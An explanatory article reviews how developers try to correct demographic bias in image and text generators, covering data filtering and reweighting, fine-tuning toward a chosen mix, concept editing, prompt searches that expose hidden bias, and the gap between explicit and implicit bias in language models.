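Before training the image generator DALL-E 2, OpenAI ran classifiers over hundreds of millions of captioned images and removed those that looked violent or sexual. The filters removed about 5% of the collection, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022). Most of those images were harmless, because OpenAI preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

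To see what the filters did, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full collection and one on the filtered version. The second copy generally produced less explicit content when asked for it. But given the prompt "a ceo", it drew almost only men, while the first copy drew some women, though fewer than men.

The filters had made the word "woman" 14% rarer in the captions and "man" only 6% rarer. OpenAI suspected that the collection showed women in more sexualised contexts, and that the classifiers might be biased too. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave similar reasons. But these losses look too small to explain the CEOs. If the two words had been equally common at first, "woman" would have gone from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. Perhaps the filters removed a larger share of the pictures of female executives, or guidance exaggerated a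 small shift. OpenAI gives no figures that would show whether either happened.

OpenAI's remedy was to make some of the remaining images count for more in training. Another classifier estimated whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and each image received the weight

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier assigns an image an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image gets a weight of 4, as if it appeared four times. OpenAI kept the classifier simple so that it would respond to broad kinds of image instead of just learning the filters' rules. With the weights, the frequencies of "woman" and "man" were within about 1% of their original values. OpenAI then trained the filtered GLIDE further with the weights, after which it behaved much more like the unfiltered copy.

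The model trained on unfiltered data already drew mostly male CEOs, so reweighting corrected only the imbalance that the filters had added. OpenAI explicitly left the original imbalance aside. A developer could use weights to go further, for example by counting every female CEO three times, but weights can't add variety to the data. If a collection has only one photograph of a woman with a particular skin condition, and training counts it a thousand times, the model mostly learns that photograph.

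Filtering training data also only partly prevents sexualised completions. Removing explicit images reduced nudity in Stable Diffusion 2.0, but such a filter leaves in many images of people in low necklines. F-Lite was trained only on images marked as safe for work and probably still produced explicit pictures.

### Four tests of an override

A change to a model can look successful on the prompts its developers had in mind and fail elsewhere. To count as a reliable override, it should pass four tests:

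1. It works in new contexts, meaning prompts or crops unlike those the developers used to make the change.
2. It improves attributes that the developers didn't train for, or at least doesn't make them worse.
3. It works on combinations. A model could draw equal numbers of men and women, and of Black and white people, while making every woman white.
4. It doesn't damage faithful requests, so a user who asks for a male nurse still gets one.

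OpenAI's reweighting has an advantage on the second and third tests because nobody has to list the attributes in advance. It reduced the frequency changes for most of the keywords OpenAI checked, but OpenAI's account includes no test of combinations or specific requests.

### Fine-tuning towards a chosen mix

Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 to produce a mix of people that the developer chooses, such as half men and half women for every occupation. A single picture can't match or miss such a target, so the training program looks at a batch:

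1. The model generates a batch of pictures, say 24, from one prompt.
2. A classifier estimates how likely each face is to be male or female.
3. The program draws 24 labels at random from the target mix and assigns them so that the pictures need as little change as possible. The most female-looking faces are first in line for the label "woman".
4. The program calculates how often each picture would get each label over many such draws. If one label comes up at least 80% of the time, it becomes that picture's target. Otherwise the picture has no target.
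5. The program adjusts the model to make the target labels more likely.

Suppose the batch shows 20 men and 4 women. With a target of half each, the ten most female-looking faces get the target "woman" and the ten most male-looking get "man". Training keeps the 4 women, pushes 6 of the men towards looking like women, and leaves the 4 faces in between without a target.

The full loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

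L = L_align + λ_img × L_img + λ_face × L_face

L_align penalises images that miss the target labels. L_img penalises differences from the image the original model would have generated from the same noise, and L_face penalises faces that don't resemble real ones. The two λs set how much L_img and L_face count.

Shen and colleagues tuned the text encoder, which turns the prompt into numbers, by adding a small set of new weights to it. They left the network that draws the picture unchanged. They trained on 1,000 occupations in the prompt "a photo of the face of a [OCCUPATION], a person", and tested on 50 others. To get their bias score, they calculated the average difference between the shares of any two groups for each occupation, then averaged the results across occupations.

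| Version of the model | Gender | Race (four groups) | Gender and race combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Tuned for gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Tuned for race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Tuned for both | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Highest possible score | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

A gender score of 0.67 corresponds to an average split of about 84 to 16, and 0.16 to a split of 58 to 42. Some of the remaining bias is noise, because even a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.10 with 60 pictures per occupation, the number used in the gender test.

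The method corrects attributes, alone or in combination, only if the developer trains for them. Tuning for gender did not improve the balance of races, and tuning for race may have made the gender balance slightly worse. Tuning for both lowered the combined score to 0.06, but the share of people aged about 40 or over fell from 20% to 15%. When Shen and colleagues added age as a third attribute, with a target of 25% older people, the share reached 24.8% and the gains on gender and race remained.

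The results on new contexts are mixed. The 50 test occupations were new to the model but appeared in familiar wording. On 40 captions from the web, such as "A philosopher reading. Oil painting.", the race score fell only from 0.39 to 0.30. The tuned model's gender score was 0.32, but the paper lists the original model's as 1.60, which is impossible on this scale, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Training on a wider range of prompts helped. When the researchers included sports in the training, the race score for held-out sports fell from 0.38 to 0.11.

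To check whether tuning had damaged the model, the researchers compared pictures made before and after it from 19 prompts by real users. The tuned model still drew squirrels, dinosaurs and, when asked, women. Some faces and cartoons looked less natural, and the rapper Snoop Dogg became less recognisable. These are the lead author's impressions of a few pictures. *LightFair* (2025), which also changes the text encoder, reports almost identical pictures before and after on 16 such prompts. A harder test would ask for groups that depart from the mix the model was tuned to produce, such as twenty male nurses in a row.

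Tuning the drawing network instead of the text encoder gave a similar gender bias score (0.22) but sometimes made skin texture worse. It also produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other. The tuning had partly optimized for the classifier's labels, so a lower bias score doesn't always mean that viewers would see a more balanced set of people.

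### Finding prompts that bring the default back

In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2025) gave Shen and colleagues' model a harder version of the first test. A language model wrote prompts one word at a time, without mentioning gender or race. At each word, classifiers used the image generator's internal activations to estimate what kind of person it would draw, and the program kept the wordings that best combined natural language with a lopsided result.

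| Prompts | Men, original | Men, tuned | White people, original | White people, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues' test prompts | 53% | 49% | 77% | 28% |
| Written by a language model | 69% | 59% | 76% | 48% |
| Written to bias the result subtly | 85% | 73% | 76% | 54% |
| Found by the strongest search | 91% | 76% | 82% | 40% |

The fine-tuned model did better than the original in every comparison, but its near-perfect balance held only for prompts like those it was trained on. With ordinary prompts written by a language model, the share of white people rose from 28% to 48%, and the share of Black people fell from 23% to 13%.

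The last two rows describe prompts designed to cause trouble, so they don't estimate what a typical user would get. The second row comes closer to estimating this, although the language model may have favoured jobs that the image model associates with men. Each row uses at most 100 prompts, with ten pictures each. The researchers had to discard 22% of the prompts from the strongest search for men because they revealed the gender, and some of the rest may still have hinted at it.

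Small additions to a prompt can greatly change the output. In the original Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A developer can't include every such phrase in training, and the visible part of a photograph may contain many cues with the same effect.

In newer models, too, the effects of fine-tuning may not carry over to new contexts. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes training FLUX.1-dev to draw a wider range of people from neutral prompts about a person. The training did not improve gender balance on 200 held-out occupation prompts.

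Balancing the number of men and women can also leave other defaults in place. The pattern Chakraborty and colleagues found, with women posing and men working, would not show up in a count. Their remedy changes how the model samples images without changing its weights. In the first steps, when the layout takes shape, the program follows the average of the model's predictions for a man and for a woman, and after that it follows the user's prompt. This reduced the difference in how the model depicted men and women by 79% to 97%, while at least 95% of the pictures still showed the requested gender.

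### Editing concepts in the weights

Fine-tuning took Shen and colleagues about two days on eight graphics processors. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, calculate new weights directly, in less than a minute per edit. They change the parts of the cross-attention layers that translate the prompt's words for the picture. If W_old is one of these blocks of weights, the new block W is the one that minimises

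Σ ‖W c_i − v_i‖² + Σ ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

The first sum runs over the concepts to edit, such as "doctor", where c_i is the numerical form of the concept and v_i is the output the developer wants for it. The second runs over the concepts to preserve, and penalises any change in their output. To balance the gender of doctors, the developer sets v_i to the old output for "doctor" plus some of the output for "female" or "male". The program then generates test pictures, counts the men and women, adjusts how much of each output it adds, and repeats until the split is within five percentage points of the target. It then adds "doctor" to the concepts to preserve, so that editing "teacher" doesn't undo the new balance.

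Across 35 occupations, the average gender imbalance fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 is an even split and 1 means everyone has the same gender. For doctors, it fell from 0.78 to 0.20, or from a split of about 89:11 to 60:40. Gandikota and colleagues show example pictures for race but no counts, because they considered automatic race labels too unreliable.

The edit carried over poorly to other occupations. When Shen and colleagues applied it to 37 occupations and tested it on their own list of 50, the gender score fell only from 0.67 to 0.59. Its inventors might have set it up better, but there is no obvious reason why editing one word at a time would affect other words.

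Gandikota and colleagues also report that combining terms in a prompt can shift the gender balance. "Person" produced 50% men, but "successful person" produced 88%. "A black person" produced 48% men, and "a native american person" produced 96%. A developer who tries to balance race by adding "native american" to an occupation may therefore also increase the share of men.

After an edit to suppress nudity, the model's pictures from ordinary captions matched their prompts almost as closely as before, with the CLIP score falling from 31.32 to 31.26. But removing 500 artists' styles at once badly damaged the model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) concludes that concept-removal methods differ in how well they preserve unrelated features.

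The nudity edit has a weakness in outpainting because it isn't designed to change what the model draws for an empty prompt. It gives the word "nudity" the same output as an empty prompt, which it treats as the safe option, and a detector flagged 49% fewer pictures after the edit. But in Crikey's test of Photoshop, the prompt was empty and the tool still added briefs.

### Whether the fixes carry over to real photographs

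These results all come from generating whole pictures. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of these fixes on inpainting or outpainting, so their effect on completions is unknown. The closest evidence is from instruction-based editing, but there Seo and colleagues added descriptions to their prompts, which doesn't change the model's weights.

The first obstacle is the blank prompt, because Shen and colleagues changed how the model reads words, and that change has little to act on when the prompt is empty. *Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) makes a similar point about concept editing, which can't correct a model that takes no prompt at all. The paper's own method can correct such a model, and so can the one in *Debias Anything* (2026), which uses a small added network to steer a batch of pictures towards chosen proportions. Both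 methods look better suited to blank-prompt completion, but the examples for models without prompts show whole faces from a generator trained on celebrity portraits.

The second obstacle is that a completion has to suit a specific person, and Fair Diffusion's steering would face it too. If a developer applied Shen and colleagues' loss to 24 completions of the same man's portrait, with a target of half men and half women, the program would push about ten of them towards a woman's body.

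Even if a tool's outputs match the population's proportions exactly, many individual pictures will still be wrong. Suppose that 10% of women in work portraits wear an open collar and 90% a buttoned one, and that the cropped photo gives no clue which it is. If fine-tuning brings the tool to exactly 10% open collars, it will still give nearly one woman in five the wrong collar. As Jalal and colleagues point out, people whom a tool misrepresents may not be comforted that it represents others in their group well.

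For clothes, always choosing the buttoned collar would be right more often, and people would mind the mistakes less. Skin colour has no equally harmless option, because any fixed choice would be wrong for a large group of people. But the face or neck usually shows the person's skin colour, so a developer should train the tool to follow that evidence instead of aiming for a mix.

Fine-tuning on the hidden parts of real photographs could help with this, especially if the developer gives extra weight to people for whom the tool makes more mistakes. The extra weight can even out the errors between groups but can't remove them. *TrueSkin* (2025) provides some encouraging evidence from text-to-image generation, where fine-tuning SDXL on pictures with labelled skin tones brought its results closer to the tone specified in the prompt. In one example, the original model gave a man darker skin than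 the prompt specified, and training gradually corrected this. But none of this would recover Laraki's real blouse from a square crop, because the missing buttons and pockets aren't in any model's weights, however it was trained.

### What tuning changes in text

Fine-tuning has clearly reduced some offensive defaults in text models' open completions, such as GPT-3's violent stories about Muslims. But InstructGPT's improvement did not carry over well to new contexts, and much of the violence returned when prompts used Muslim names.

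Researchers have since studied this gap as a difference between *explicit* bias, which a model shows when a question is openly about a group, and *implicit* bias, which appears only in indirect tasks. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared Meta's language model Llama 3 70B before and after its final tuning. In explicit prompts, they asked whether the model agreed, for example, that black is related to "revolver" and white to "wallet". In implicit prompts, they asked it to pair the words itself. The share of explicit prompts that received biased answers fell from 49.6% before tuning to 8.1% after. On the implicit prompts, the share of answers that linked "black" with weapons, guilt or negative words rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%.

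Sun and colleagues argue that tuning makes the model less likely to represent "black" and "white" as possible references to race, so its safeguards aren't triggered. They tested this on a smaller tuned Llama by replacing its internal activations for the two words with those from the phrase "Race: black and white". Implicit bias fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

The 91.4% is weaker evidence of racial bias than it looks, since the tuned model may be reading "black" as a colour and pairing it with "revolver" because guns are often black. The figure was almost the same, 93.6%, when the prompt specified that the words were colours. It dropped to 38.5%, which is below chance, when Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead. Muslim names had the opposite effect on InstructGPT. Names therefore don't bring back a hidden bias in every tuned model, though the models and tasks differ.

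Other studies find that tuning reduces explicit bias more than implicit bias. The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) cites work by Hofmann and colleagues in which larger models and training on human feedback reduced explicit bias but did little to reduce implicit bias. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) reports the same limited effect of tuning and adds that implicit bias grew as models and their training data got larger.

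More recent results suggest that the gap between implicit and explicit bias isn't inevitable. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test that suggests a person's group through typical characteristics, all eight models with public weights showed more implicit than explicit bias when the text didn't settle the answer. Three commercial models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, scored nearly the same on both. They still tended to guess when they should have said the text didn't give the answer, but their guesses followed stereotypes less. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, found that letting a model reason before answering significantly reduced implicit bias in some model families but not all.

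Pairing words and answering set questions are quite different from finishing someone's email. A model that links "black" with "revolver" in a forced choice might never mention either in a story. Another might pass every such test and still give a nurse a woman's name each time. Researchers could test this more directly by giving both versions of Llama 3 the same few hundred unfinished sentences, some naming a group and some only hinting at it, and counting what each version writes.
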